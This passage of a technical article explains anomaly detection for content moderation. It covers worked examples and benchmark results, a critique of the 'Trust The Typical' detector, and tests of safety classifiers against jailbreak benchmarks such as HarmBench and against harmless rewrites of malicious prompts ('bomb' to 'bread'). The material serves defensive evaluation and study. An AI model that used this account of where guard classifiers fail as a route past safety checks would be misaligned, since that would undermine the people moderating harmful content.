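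Mahalanobis distance takes about 17 million multiplications for an item of the same size, however much reference data there is. It treats the reference data as a single cluster, so it can miss unusual items that fall between clusters. If half the reference items lie around −5 on some scale and half around 5, an item at 0 is exactly at the average and scores zero, even though no reference item is near it. The calculation also requires the inverse of the covariance matrix S, which doesn't exist when there are fewer reference items than numbers in each item. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of S.

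A Gaussian mixture handles separate groups by fitting several clouds, each with its own weight wⱼ, centre mⱼ and spread Sⱼ. N is the bell-shaped density of a cloud. Chen and colleagues tried between 3 and 100 clouds and ignored correlations within each one, which avoids the large matrix. The risk of using many clouds is that a large batch of undetected scams in the reference data can get its own cloud.

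In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels*, Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen (2021) group ordinary images into clusters automatically and expect some assignments to be wrong. Wrong assignments distort a cluster's covariance matrix, so the ellipse it defines can end up containing an anomaly. They therefore prefer the distance to the single nearest ordinary image, which doesn't depend on the shape of any cluster.

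A one-class SVM draws a boundary by comparing x with selected reference items, called support vectors. Training determines the weight αᵢ of each support vector xᵢ and the offset ρ in the formula. The setting γ controls how quickly a support vector's influence fades with distance. The setting ν is the maximum share of reference items left outside the boundary and the minimum share that become support vectors. With 165,000 reference items and ν = 0.1, scoring one new item takes at least 16,500 comparisons.

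An isolation forest builds many trees, each of which repeatedly cuts the data at a random value of a random feature until item x is alone. The score of x is 2^(−h/c), where h is the average number of cuts needed to isolate x and c is the number expected for an average item. For trees built on 256 items, c is about 10.2, so an item isolated after an average of four cuts scores 0.76 and an average item scores 0.5. Each cut uses one feature, which makes the method fast but poorly suited to embeddings, where meaning is spread over thousands of numbers.

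Perplexity is calculated from the text itself. If a language model gives each token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Gibberish scores very high, but a fluent threat may get an ordinary score. The reference data is the text the language model was trained on, unless someone trains it further on the site's own posts.

Reconstruction error measures how much x differs from a version rebuilt after compressing x into fewer numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses and rebuilds x using only the directions in which the reference data varies most, while an autoencoder uses a neural network. Both learn to compress what is common in the reference data, including any common harmful content.

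None of these scores has a natural cut-off. A team can score some held-out reference data and choose the threshold that, say, 1% of it exceeds. On a site with a million ordinary posts a day, that threshold would send about 10,000 harmless posts to reviewers. Scales also vary between models. For the same kind of score, Chen and colleagues needed a threshold of 18.9 on one language model and 2,094 on another, so a team needs to rescale an anomaly score before adding it to a classifier's score.

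### Two scores worked out by hand

Two numbers from 1 to 5 can represent each review on a shopping site: how positive the wording is and how many stars the reviewer gave. The reference data consists of five reviews, at (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 3), (4, 5) and (5, 4). In these reviews, more positive wording mostly goes with more stars.

Two new reviews have equally warm wording, but the one at (4, 4) gives four stars and the one at (4, 2) gives two. Both are √2, or about 1.41, from the reference average of (3, 3), so plain distance from the average doesn't distinguish them.

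With k = 2, the nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the second-closest reference review. The ordinary review is 1 away from both (4, 5) and (5, 4), so it scores 1. The odd review is 1.41 away from the closest reference review, (3, 3), and √(2² + 1²) = 2.24 away from the next closest, (2, 1) and (5, 4), so it scores 2.24.

For Mahalanobis distance, each of the two numbers has a variance of 2 in the reference data, and their covariance is 1.6. The determinant of S is 2 × 2 − 1.6 × 1.6 = 1.44. With two features of equal variance, the squared distance simplifies to

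(2a² − 3.2ab + 2b²) / 1.44,

where a and b are the differences from the average. The ordinary review has a = 1 and b = 1, which gives 0.8/1.44 = 0.56 and a distance of 0.75. The odd review has a = 1 and b = −1, which gives 7.2/1.44 = 5 and a distance of 2.24. Mahalanobis distance rates the odd review three times as unusual as the ordinary one, because the reference data contains hardly any reviews whose wording and stars disagree.

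The example also shows the effect undetected harm can have. Suppose the odd review is part of a scam, and the reference data already contains two earlier copies.

| | Ordinary review | Odd review |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, clean reference data | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| Nearest neighbour, two copies included | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Mahalanobis, clean reference data | 0.75 | 2.24 |
| Mahalanobis, two copies included | 1.01 | 1.21 |

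The nearest-neighbour ranking has reversed, and the scam now gets the lowest possible score, as if it were a completely ordinary review. The Mahalanobis ranking is unchanged, but the margin is now small, because the copies pulled the average towards themselves and increased the spread in their direction. On a real site, two copies among a million reviews would barely change the Mahalanobis scores, but they would still reduce the scam's nearest-neighbour score for k = 2 to zero.

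### Why density models can favour foreign data

A density model learns which items are likely, so items with a low density can be flagged as anomalies. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this method can fail completely. They trained a neural density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things such as dogs, horses and trucks, and then gave it photographs of house numbers from a collection called SVHN.

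The team reported density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means that the model assigns the data a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 photographs not used in training averaged 3.46, and the house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image contains 3,072 numbers, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. A model trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a lower score (1.83) than clothing (2.96). The whole range of scores had shifted, so a few extreme images do not explain the effect. Two other types of density model behaved the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

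Much of the explanation is that the foreign images vary less. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) describes such data as sitting inside the training data, with the same average but a smaller spread. Nalisnick and colleagues derive an approximation for the gap in average log density. In one dimension, with equal averages, it is

gap ≈ ½ × curvature × (foreign variance − reference variance).

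The curvature describes how sharply the log density bends at the average, and it is negative at a peak. For a bell curve with variance 1, it is −1. If the foreign data has variance 0.25, its average log density is higher by ½ × (−1) × (0.25 − 1) = 0.375.

The effect becomes extreme with many dimensions. If each of 3,072 independent numbers has variance 1, nearly all reference items lie about 55 units from the centre. Foreign items with variance 0.25 lie about 28 units from it, where the density is higher but there are almost no reference items, because the region is so small compared with the space further out. Mahalanobis distance fails in the same way in this example, since items near the centre also score as ordinary.

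*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem arises particularly when the foreign data is simpler than the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) suggests that it might be fundamental to generative models. In figures collected by Cohen and colleagues, with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, Glow's raw density had an AUROC of 0.083 for detecting images of house numbers, which means it usually rated them as less unusual than the CIFAR-10 images. Adjusting for the complexity of each image raised the AUROC to 0.95.

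These experiments used images, but perplexity may have a similar weakness. A scam that repeats one sentence ten times is easy to predict after the first repetition, so its perplexity can be lower than that of normal conversation. Reviewing some items with unusually low scores, as well as those with the highest, is a precaution that takes little effort.

### What the text benchmarks found

Xiao and Fan compared ten general-purpose detectors, each with 33 versions of text embeddings, on 12 tasks. They fitted the detectors only to ordinary texts and then tested them on a mixture of ordinary and anomalous texts. The table gives the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour score.

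| Embedding | SMS spam | Average over 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| BERT | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Average of all 33 versions | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Best version for each task | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Changing the embedding moved the spam result from worse than guessing to very good, while changing the detector had less effect. When each detector had its best embedding for spam, all ten scored between 0.90 and 0.95. Across the 12 tasks, the nearest-neighbour score averaged 0.91, a one-class SVM 0.90, an autoencoder 0.89 and an isolation forest 0.81. With good embeddings, deep detectors therefore had no advantage over simple ones.

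Picking the best embedding for each task, however, requires labelled anomalies, which somebody looking for an unknown harm doesn't have. Averaged over all the embeddings, the autoencoder came first, at 0.79 against 0.78 for the nearest-neighbour score. That difference is too small to justify a more complicated system, but the ranking does depend on whether one uses the best embedding for each task or averages over all of them.

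Only the SMS task involves anything like harmful content. In the others, the "anomalies" are things like negative film reviews or abstracts from any field except psychology. Embedding-based detectors did poorly on the film reviews, presumably because a negative review isn't unusual in any way that the embedding measures.

Xiao and Fan also tried giving a language model 100 ordinary texts and asking it to score new ones. With Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, this averaged an AUROC of only about 0.55, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for detectors using embeddings. On short film reviews, however, the prompted models scored about 0.8, compared with 0.5 for the detectors. The models could distinguish praise from criticism without measuring distances between embeddings. Both language models are old and small by current standards, so newer ones would probably do better.

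*TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight embeddings and eight detectors directly on spam and hate speech. The reference data included the anomalies, about 3% to 5% of each collection, so this setup is closer to fitting a detector on recent traffic than Xiao and Fan's, which used clean data. The two middle columns below use the same OpenAI embedding, text-embedding-ada-002. ECOD is a simple detector that looks for extreme values in each feature separately.

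| Content | Anomalies | Nearest neighbour | ECOD | Best of all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 146 of 3,578 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| SMS spam | 144 of 4,969 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Hate speech | 124 of 4,287 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

Email spam is easy to detect because much of it looks strange. For example, one message selling painkillers misspells nearly every word. MiniLM, a small embedding model, detected email spam as well as OpenAI's largest embedding model did.

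On SMS spam, the nearest-neighbour score ranked most spam as more ordinary than real messages. Cao and colleagues found that spam forms tight clusters, so with 144 spam messages in the reference data, the closest neighbours of a spam message are often other spam. This can't fully explain the result, because Xiao and Fan got similarly bad results from GloVe and BERT with clean reference data. Real messages also vary widely, and a spam message may be closer to some of them than they are to one another.

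For hate speech, even the best combination reached only 0.64, and many fell below 0.5. Cao and colleagues found the hateful posts scattered among the normal ones, even though hate speech is rare and varied, as Barrett and colleagues say. Whether a post is hateful often depends on sarcasm, cultural references or what came earlier in the conversation, which an embedding of a single post may not capture. A general-purpose embedding and a standard detector are therefore unlikely to help a moderator much in finding new kinds of hate speech.

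### Scoring sparse features within clusters

Chen and colleagues at ETH Zürich look for a better signal inside the language model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's activations as a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. For LLaMA3-8B, it turns 4,096 activations into 16,384 features, with only around a hundred active at once. Similar texts tend to activate many of the same features.

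The simpler of their two detectors, FreqMask-KM, works as follows on LLaMA3-8B:

1. Run the model on safe examples and record its activations at the last token of its own response.
2. Convert the activations into sparse features.
3. Group the safe examples into 100 clusters and find the centre of each.
4. Keep only the 400 features that are active most often across all the safe examples.
5. For a new item, find the nearest cluster centre and add up the absolute differences from it over those 400 features.

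If only three features remained, with the centre at (2, 0, 1) and the new item at (0, 3, 1), the score would be 2 + 3 + 0 = 5.

Clusters help because an ordinary maths answer looks different from an ordinary piece of code. Within a typical cluster on LLaMA3-8B, 22 directions account for 90% of the variation in the cluster's most active features, compared with 72 for the safe data as a whole. A new item can therefore differ from its neighbours in fewer ways without being scored as unusual.

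The safe data consisted of about 206,000 examples. They included maths problems, programming tasks and general instructions, along with the safe parts of the three collections used for testing. Chen and colleagues fitted the detectors to 80% of these and kept the rest for evaluation. The unsafe test data, about 314,000 examples, came from BeaverTails (harmful requests), ToxiGen (toxic and hateful language) and HarmBench (jailbreaks). These are the results on LLaMA3-8B, averaged over the three collections:

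| Method | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| FreqMask-KM | 0.937 | 0.457 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.913 | 0.409 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.906 | 0.381 |
| One-class SVM | 0.841 | 0.185 |
| Deep SVDD (a neural one-class detector) | 0.475 | 0.036 |
| Supervised probe | 0.972 | 0.905 |

The supervised probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples. At a 5% false positive rate, it finds twice as much of the unsafe content as FreqMask-KM, although its lead in AUROC looks small. If one item in 1,000 were unsafe, about 0.9% of the items FreqMask-KM flags would be unsafe, compared with 1.8% for the probe.

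FreqMask-KM's lead over the older methods is modest and inconsistent. Averaged over the five larger models in the study, it scored 0.904, a Gaussian mixture 0.903 and Mahalanobis distance 0.893. The second ETH detector, which learns a separate set of features for each cluster and scores reconstruction error, reached 0.909 but took about an hour to fit instead of ten minutes.

It's also unclear which part of the method accounts for its performance. On LLaMA3-8B, using all 16,384 features gave the same AUROC as using the selected 400. On two other models, selecting features raised AUROC, by 0.119 on GPT-oss-20B and 0.090 on Gemma 4 26B. But choosing the most active features separately for each cluster, which seems closer to the idea behind the method, lowered the average AUROC over the larger models from 0.904 to 0.790.

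Chen and colleagues chose settings such as the number of clusters by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. Some results are very sensitive to these settings. On Ministral-8B, 50 clusters gave an AUROC of 0.914, while 25 and 100 clusters both gave about 0.77. A team with no examples of the harm would have no obvious way to know that 50 was the right number.

The detector did worse when the test included harmless content of kinds missing from its reference data. Chen and colleagues added two such collections, one of everyday sentence-completion questions and one of ordinary requests for help. AUROC on LLaMA3-8B fell to 0.712. On three of the six models it dropped below 0.5, which means the detector tended to score the new harmless content as more unusual than the unsafe content.

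They then corrected the scores using a small labelled sample of 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, plus half of the familiar safe examples. The correction replaces each score s with a·s + b, where a and b differ for each cluster. Using the same a and b for every cluster, with a > 0, would not change the ranking. The correction raised AUROC on LLaMA3-8B to 0.978 and reduced the share of new harmless items wrongly flagged from 15.5% to 1.5%.

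That is a large improvement, but 1% of the unsafe data is still about 3,100 labelled examples. With only about ten examples of each kind, AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.89 across the six models. A supervised probe in the same comparison on LLaMA3-8B reached 0.967, so the method lost much of its advantage over an ordinary classifier once labels were available.

The correction works largely by learning which clusters each kind of content falls into. Half the unsafe examples fell into between two and nine clusters, depending on the model, and half the new harmless ones fell into between one and three other clusters. Raising scores in the first group of clusters and lowering them in the second separates unsafe from harmless content well. A harm unlike any in the labelled sample might fall in neither group, so its score wouldn't be raised, or it might fall in the harmless group, where a lower score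 would make it harder to find. The test can't show how often this happens, because the unsafe examples used for the correction came from the same three collections as those used to evaluate it.

Anyone adapting the method for a social network would also need to retest it, because it scores a language model's response to a message, not the message itself. The refusal of a dangerous request can therefore count as safe, and Chen and colleagues put correct refusals of HarmBench attacks in their safe data. This makes sense for checking a chatbot's output, but a moderator looking for a new kind of attack would want to see the request even when the chatbot refused it.

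## Testing whether unusual means harmful

An anomaly detector helps moderators only if harmful content differs from ordinary content more than unusual but harmless content does. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for this assumption in *Trust The Typical*, where they build a detector that learns only from safe text. They argue that prompts written to attack a language model must depart from normal language, which makes them out-of-distribution by definition. If so, a good model of safe text is enough to detect them without a list of possible harms. Their detector does extremely well on offensive tweets but badly on many harmful questions, and the tweet results may be due in large part to where the texts came from.

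### How Trust The Typical works

The method has four steps:

1. Turn each text into three embeddings, using the models Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2.
2. Draw a ball around each reference text that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the reference texts. Draw a ball around each new text that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new texts.
3. For each embedding, compute four measures of how the two sets of balls overlap.
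4. Fit a Gaussian mixture or a one-class SVM to the resulting 12 numbers, using only safe texts. A new text with improbable numbers gets a high anomaly score.

| Neighbourhood measure | What it records for a new text |
|---|---|
| Precision | Whether the text lies inside any reference text's ball |
| Density | How many reference balls contain the text, divided by k times the number of reference texts |
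| Recall | The share of reference texts inside the new text's own ball |
| Coverage | Whether the new text's own ball contains any reference text |

Despite their names, these measures are unrelated to the usual precision, recall and coverage of a detector.

Suppose the reference texts lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, k is 1, and a new text lies at 5. Each reference ball has a radius of 1, so none reaches the new text, and its precision and density are 0. Its recall and coverage depend on the other new texts in the batch. If another new text lies at 5.1, the ball around the text at 5 has a radius of 0.1 and contains no reference text, so recall and coverage are also 0. If the closest other new text is an ordinary one at 2.5, the ball has a radius of 2.5 and contains the reference text at 3, so coverage is 1 and recall is 0.25.

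### Easy tweets and hard questions

Ganguly and colleagues fitted the detector to about 40,000 safe texts, mostly from collections of instructions for chatbots, such as Alpaca and Dolly. They tested it on held-out safe texts mixed with harmful ones from public benchmarks.

Their main error measure is FPR@95, which they define as the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. By that definition, the false positive rate was 2.0% on OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, and 3.5% on a similar collection by Davidson and others. But the published numbers fit a different definition, one that divides by the number of harmful prompts. One test used 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, and its rate of 4.35% matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. Another test used 600 harmful prompts and 1,500 safe ones, and its rate of 22.17% matches 133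 out of 600 but no whole number out of 1,500.

The rate therefore seems to be the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector flags 5% of safe ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in that sense. The difference affects how much of a review queue is harmful. If one text in 1,000 is harmful, catching 95% of harmful texts while flagging 2% of safe ones gives a precision of 4.5%, while catching 98% and flagging 5% gives 1.9%.

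The table follows the second reading. Each range covers the two versions of the detector.

| Harmful texts | AUROC | Harmful texts missed when 5% of safe ones are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 0.989–0.994 | 2.0–2.5% |
| Davidson (hateful and offensive tweets) | 0.987–0.991 | 3.5–3.7% |
| AdvBench (direct harmful requests) | 0.958–0.968 | 15.8–17.3% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.758–0.810 | 58.5–67.0% |
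| BeaverTails (harmful requests) | 0.608–0.728 | 78.5–87.6% |
| XSTest (questions that test whether models confuse alarming words with harm) | 0.580–0.679 | 81.4–87.6% |

The tweet results are very good, but the lead over other systems is smaller than Ganguly and colleagues say. They compare their 2.0% and 3.5% with 75.2% and 61.7% for "the best baseline", a guard model called DuoGuard. But they also report lower figures for Google's Perspective API, 51.7% on OffensEval and 10.7% on Davidson.

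BeaverTails and XSTest are a more serious problem for the assumption. Their texts look like what people usually type into a chatbot, and the detector gives many of them ordinary scores. At this setting, it would miss at least three-quarters of the texts.

Even the good results may not carry over to live traffic, because they rely on neighbourhood recall and coverage, the two measures that change with the batch. *Forte* (2024), the image method the detector is based on, describes these measures as turning it into a two-sample test, which compares one collection with another. In a separate experiment on four benchmarks, the detector missed less than 2% of harmful texts with all four measures, but 21% to 35% with only precision and density. A benchmark can supply thousands of similar harmful texts at once, which keeps the balls around them small. With a base rate of 0.1%, a batch of 1,000 live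 messages would contain about one harmful message, so the higher miss rates are probably a better guide to performance on live traffic.

The choice of embedding also matters. When Ganguly and colleagues tried larger embedding models, the share of harmful tweets missed on OffensEval rose from 2–3% to 28–41%. Their detector still did much better than the older methods in that experiment. But a more capable embedding should make offensive meaning easier to detect, so the higher miss rate suggests that some of the original performance came from something other than detecting offensive meaning.

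### Harm or just a different source

In the toxicity tests, the safe texts came from the instruction collections and the harmful ones from each benchmark. A tweet full of hashtags and user names looks different from a request to summarise an article, whether or not the tweet is offensive, so the detector could get a nearly perfect score by recognising tweets. This is an inference, because none of the published tests measures how often the detector flags harmless tweets.

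Ganguly and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their measures change when new texts come from a different distribution than the reference texts. Harmless tweets also come from a different distribution than chatbot instructions, so the measures could change for them too.

A rough comparison with the benchmark by Cao and colleagues supports the suspicion. They tested standard detectors on harmful and harmless tweets from the same collections, including OLID, the dataset used in OffensEval. Both papers report nearest-neighbour scores.

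| Harmful tweets from | AUROC when the harmless texts are instructions | Best AUROC when the harmless texts are tweets from the same collection |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (OLID) | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Davidson | 0.77 | 0.64 |

The setups also used different embeddings, and about 3% of Cao and colleagues' reference data was harmful. Their OLID sample had only 21 offensive tweets, so its AUROC could easily be off by 0.1. Still, a moderator on Twitter faces the situation in the last column.

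The appendices of *Trust The Typical* contain one fairly good control. OR-Bench contains safe prompts that language models often refuse by mistake and toxic prompts that they should refuse. Ganguly and colleagues fitted their detector to 3,500 of the safe prompts and tested it on 1,500 more and 600 toxic ones. AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.93, and the detector missed 22% to 25% of the toxic prompts. A Gaussian mixture fitted to ordinary embeddings reached only 0.75. Unless the makers of OR-Bench wrote its safe and toxic prompts in noticeably different ways, the detector is picking up more than where a prompt came from. DuoGuard also scored 0.93, so on this test the detector did about as well without examples of harm as DuoGuard did with them.

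Another same-source test gave the opposite result. Anthropic's HH-RLHF data contains pairs of chatbot responses in which people preferred one to the other. Ganguly and colleagues treated the preferred responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, and AUROC was about 0.5 for every method they tried. They explain that the "safe" responses contained a lot of profanity and were nearly identical to the rejected ones. That makes it an extreme test, although real traffic also contains plenty of profanity. In their appendix, they list HH-RLHF as one of four sources of safe text for the main tests, but in the main text they name only the other three and say the safe data contains nothing toxic.

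The remaining tests don't settle whether unusual means harmful. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.98 on 46 harmful requests disguised as study questions, but the safe prompts came from a different source, Dolly. On WildGuardMix it reached 0.86 to 0.90. WildGuardMix has its own harm labels, so its harmless prompts could have served as a same-source control, but Ganguly and colleagues again took the safe prompts from their instruction data. They also counted every adversarially worded prompt as harmful, regardless of its harm label.

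Trained classifiers can easily learn to recognize the source of a text. For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 collections of prompts, six entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. A classifier using a language model's internal activations could identify a prompt's collection up to 96.6% of the time. Fomin then trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts and tested them on collections excluded from their training. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. The drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four language models, and standard remedies such as reweighting the training examples didn't eliminate it.

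In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o make malicious prompts harmless while keeping their form, so that, for example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Classifiers that flagged nearly all the originals also flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o then rephrased the rewrites so that they no longer shared the malicious prompts' form, the classifiers correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

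An anomaly detector is trained without labels, so it can't learn the same shortcuts from them, but it also gets no signal that wording and format don't matter. The problem is hard to remove even in classifiers trained with labels. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) improves how well such classifiers transfer to new data by adding a classification instruction to each prompt, and the gain remains when the instruction contains no words about attacks. The paper doesn't claim that the classifier has learned to recognise true harmfulness.

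### A fair test

A better test would take the reference data and all the test items from the same service and the same period, with labels from the same people. It would also have these features:

- Harmful items would be as rare in each batch as they are in live traffic.
- The team would choose the detector's settings without using the kinds of harm in the test.
- A control group of harmless items from another source would show how strongly the detector reacts to source alone.
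- Matched pairs, such as the bomb and bread prompts, would show whether it reacts to a change in harm when the form stays the same.

A control group of harmless tweets would be easy to add to *Trust The Typical*. Suppose the detector flags 5% of harmless instructions and 98% of offensive tweets. If it also flags 95% of harmless tweets, it is mostly detecting tweets. If it flags only 10% of them, it is responding to the offensive content. The published numbers are consistent with both outcomes.

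### Why Mahalanobis distance did so badly

Ganguly and colleagues also tested Mahalanobis distance, which had an AUROC of 0.27 on AdvBench, 0.25 on BeaverTails and 0.23 on XSTest. But the team at ETH Zürich that scored language-model activations found that the same distance had an average AUROC of 0.91 on three collections that included BeaverTails.

An AUROC of 0.25 means that the distance usually ranks harmful requests as more ordinary than safe ones. Reversing the ranking would give 0.75, so the distance does help separate the two, but in the opposite direction from the one expected. This is probably because the safe instructions cover a huge range of subjects and formats, while many harmful requests are short and plain and so lie nearer the middle. The ETH team also included safe examples from its test collections in the reference data, which made the safe test items less likely to seem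 unusual.

Adapting older methods to text may have weakened some of them further. Relative Mahalanobis distance, for example, compares an item's distance from a known class with its distance from the data as a whole. Ganguly and colleagues had no classes, so they used a random subset of the reference data instead. A random subset has nearly the same average and spread as the full set, so the two distances almost cancel, leaving mostly noise.

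Results also vary within *Trust The Typical*. In one figure, Mahalanobis distance reaches an AUROC of 0.944 on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, compared with 0.62 to 0.73 in the main toxicity tests. A companion figure uses only Alpaca as its safe text. If the first figure does too, the narrower reference data could explain much of the difference.

Li and colleagues found a more general weakness in tests on image models. Mahalanobis distance counts differences in every direction, including many that are irrelevant to what the operator is looking for. When they kept only the directions most useful for detecting one set of foreign images, AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set made detection worse on others, and finding them required examples of the foreign images. Nobody has such examples for an unknown harm.

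### Changes of style and changes of content

Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues (2022), in *Env-Aware Anomaly Detection*, divide what varies in data into content, which matters for the task, and style, which doesn't. New data can differ from the reference data in style, content, both or neither. They consider a difference in both the most realistic case, where a good detector would flag new content and ignore new style. In moderation, moving from chatbot instructions to harmless tweets mostly changes the style, while replacing "bread" with "bomb" changes only the content.

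The experiments used photographs from wildlife cameras, treating lighting, background and vegetation as style and an unfamiliar kind of animal as an anomaly. One embedding was trained by treating similar photographs from different locations as matching pairs, which encourages it to ignore location. Its AUROC averaged 0.717 over eight detectors, compared with 0.630 for an embedding from ordinary supervised training. However, a similar training method that did not use locations reached 0.704, so ignoring location accounts for only a small part of the gain.

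A moderation team could try the same approach by treating each language, forum or app as a separate location. The wildlife results don't show that this would work for text. The line between style and content is also less clear in text. For example, an insult spelled out in emoji differs from an ordinary insult mainly in style. An embedding that ignored emoji would wrongly flag fewer playful posts, but it would also miss the insult.

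### What safe data alone can't settle

Li and colleagues argue that most out-of-distribution detectors measure the wrong thing, because an item from a different distribution can still have features close to those of the training data. They trained a model on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect dogs. Mahalanobis distance scored an AUROC of 0.537, because telling cats from aeroplanes and trucks doesn't require the features that separate cats from dogs. A moderation team would face the same risk if it took its embedding from a classifier trained on insults and spam. General-purpose embeddings contain more information, but using a larger model doesn't remove the problem entirely. With a very large image model, a classifier that had seen examples of both groups still had an error of more than 5% on a difficult comparison.

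Density models have a related problem. Let s(x) be how common an item like x is among harmless content, h(x) how common it is among harmful content, and π the base rate. The chance that x is harmful is

π·h(x) / (π·h(x) + (1 − π)·s(x)).

An anomaly detector fitted to safe data estimates only s(x). Suppose one review in 1,000 is harmful. If 2% of both harmless and harmful reviews are in verse, a review in verse has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If 5% of harmless reviews and 50% of harmful ones ask readers to continue by private message, a review that does so has about a 1% chance. Reviews that ask for private messages are more common than reviews in verse, so they get a lower anomaly score, but they are about ten times as likely to be harmful.

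A more accurate model of safe data can make detection worse. In an example from Li and colleagues, ordinary items follow a bell curve centred on 0, and foreign items follow one of the same width centred on 2. An accurate model of the ordinary items flags both very high and very low values, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A wrong model centred far below 0 treats higher values as more unusual, and its AUROC is 0.92. But choosing the wrong model on purpose requires knowing whether foreign items tend to have higher or lower values than ordinary ones.

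Fang, Li and Liu (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that, in several settings, no algorithm can reliably learn to detect out-of-distribution data without knowing what it looks like. The difficulty is easy to see when safe and harmful posts overlap. Suppose safe posts are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and harmful posts are spread evenly either between 8 and 12 or between −2 and 2. Flagging everything outside the safe range catches half the harmful posts in either case. Also flagging everything above 8 would catch all of them in the first case but no more in the second, and would wrongly flag 20% of safe posts in both. The safe posts are the same in both cases, so there is no way to tell from them which choice is better.

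Fang and colleagues add that some of the conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find that several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability. This weaker standard lets the required sample size differ from problem to problem, whereas uniform learnability requires one size that is large enough for every problem of a given type. The weaker guarantee is less useful to an operator, who may not be able to tell in advance how much safe data is enough. These results also concern finding content from another distribution, which may still be harmless.

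### Who gets flagged by mistake

Harmless posts by people who write differently from the majority can get high anomaly scores even if the detector has no information about who wrote them. Suppose two dialects are equally varied, but one supplies 98% of the reference data and the other 2%. The smaller dialect then has 1/49 as many reference posts. If posts vary in about ten independent directions, a post in the smaller dialect will be about 48% farther from the nearest similar post than one in the larger dialect, because 49^(1/10) is about 1.48. A detector that uses nearest-neighbour distance will therefore give posts in the smaller dialect higher anomaly scores.

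An overall false positive rate can hide the effect:

| Group | Share of harmless posts | False positive rate | Share of all false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger dialect | 98% | 0.8% | 78% |
| Smaller dialect | 2% | 10.8% | 22% |
| Everyone | 100% | 1.0% | 100% |

These numbers are invented, but *Trust The Typical* reports no false positive rates by dialect or social group that could replace them. Its multilingual tests don't provide such rates either. On one benchmark, the detector's AUROC was about 0.98 in each of 14 languages, which Ganguly and colleagues take as evidence that one model can enforce the same safety standard worldwide. But the benchmark contained only harmful prompts in each language. A detector that also flagged harmless requests in Hindi or Turkish could get the same score, and people who write in those languages would have far more of their messages sent for review.

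Unusual vocabulary can cause mistakes too. Wang and colleagues tested their trained classifiers on harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, a routine programming task. The classifiers wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of them. Nurses asking about overdoses, or people discussing abuse they have suffered, could be wrongly flagged in the same way.

The most direct remedy is to add vetted harmless posts from the affected groups to the reference data. This gives those groups' posts closer neighbours, which lowers their anomaly scores without changing anyone else's much. It requires reviewers who understand the dialect, since others may mistake ordinary slang for abuse and leave it out.

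A team can also set a separate threshold for each language or community, so that each has a false positive rate of 1%. A small group's threshold will be unreliable if it is based on few posts. With 200 harmless posts, for example, it depends on the two highest scores. Raising a group's threshold can also cause the team to miss harmful posts within the group, including those aimed at its own members. Grouping by language or forum at least avoids having to guess a user's ethnicity.

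A third option is to compare the density around an item with the density around its neighbours, so that a post in a sparse region looks unusual only if it is more isolated than the posts near it. The local outlier factor, an established detector, does this. It was among the weaker methods in Cao and colleagues' benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.38 on email spam, compared with 0.89 for the nearest-neighbour score on the same embedding. Spam that forms its own tight cluster looks normal by this measure, as do posts in a small dialect.

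A team can check whichever remedy it chooses by having people review a random sample of harmless posts from each group and comparing what share the detector flagged. The team needs about 1,500 harmless posts per group to estimate a false positive rate of around 1% to within half a percentage point.

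## Running a classifier and an anomaly detector together

A classifier and an anomaly detector make different mistakes, so a team that runs both should find more harmful content than a team that runs only one. In the broadest test of this idea, adding anomaly scores raised average recall from 31% to 39% on seven kinds of failure that the classifier had not been trained on, at the same false positive rate on familiar content. It also caused a large number of false alarms on harmless content in an unfamiliar language.

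### Ways to combine the scores

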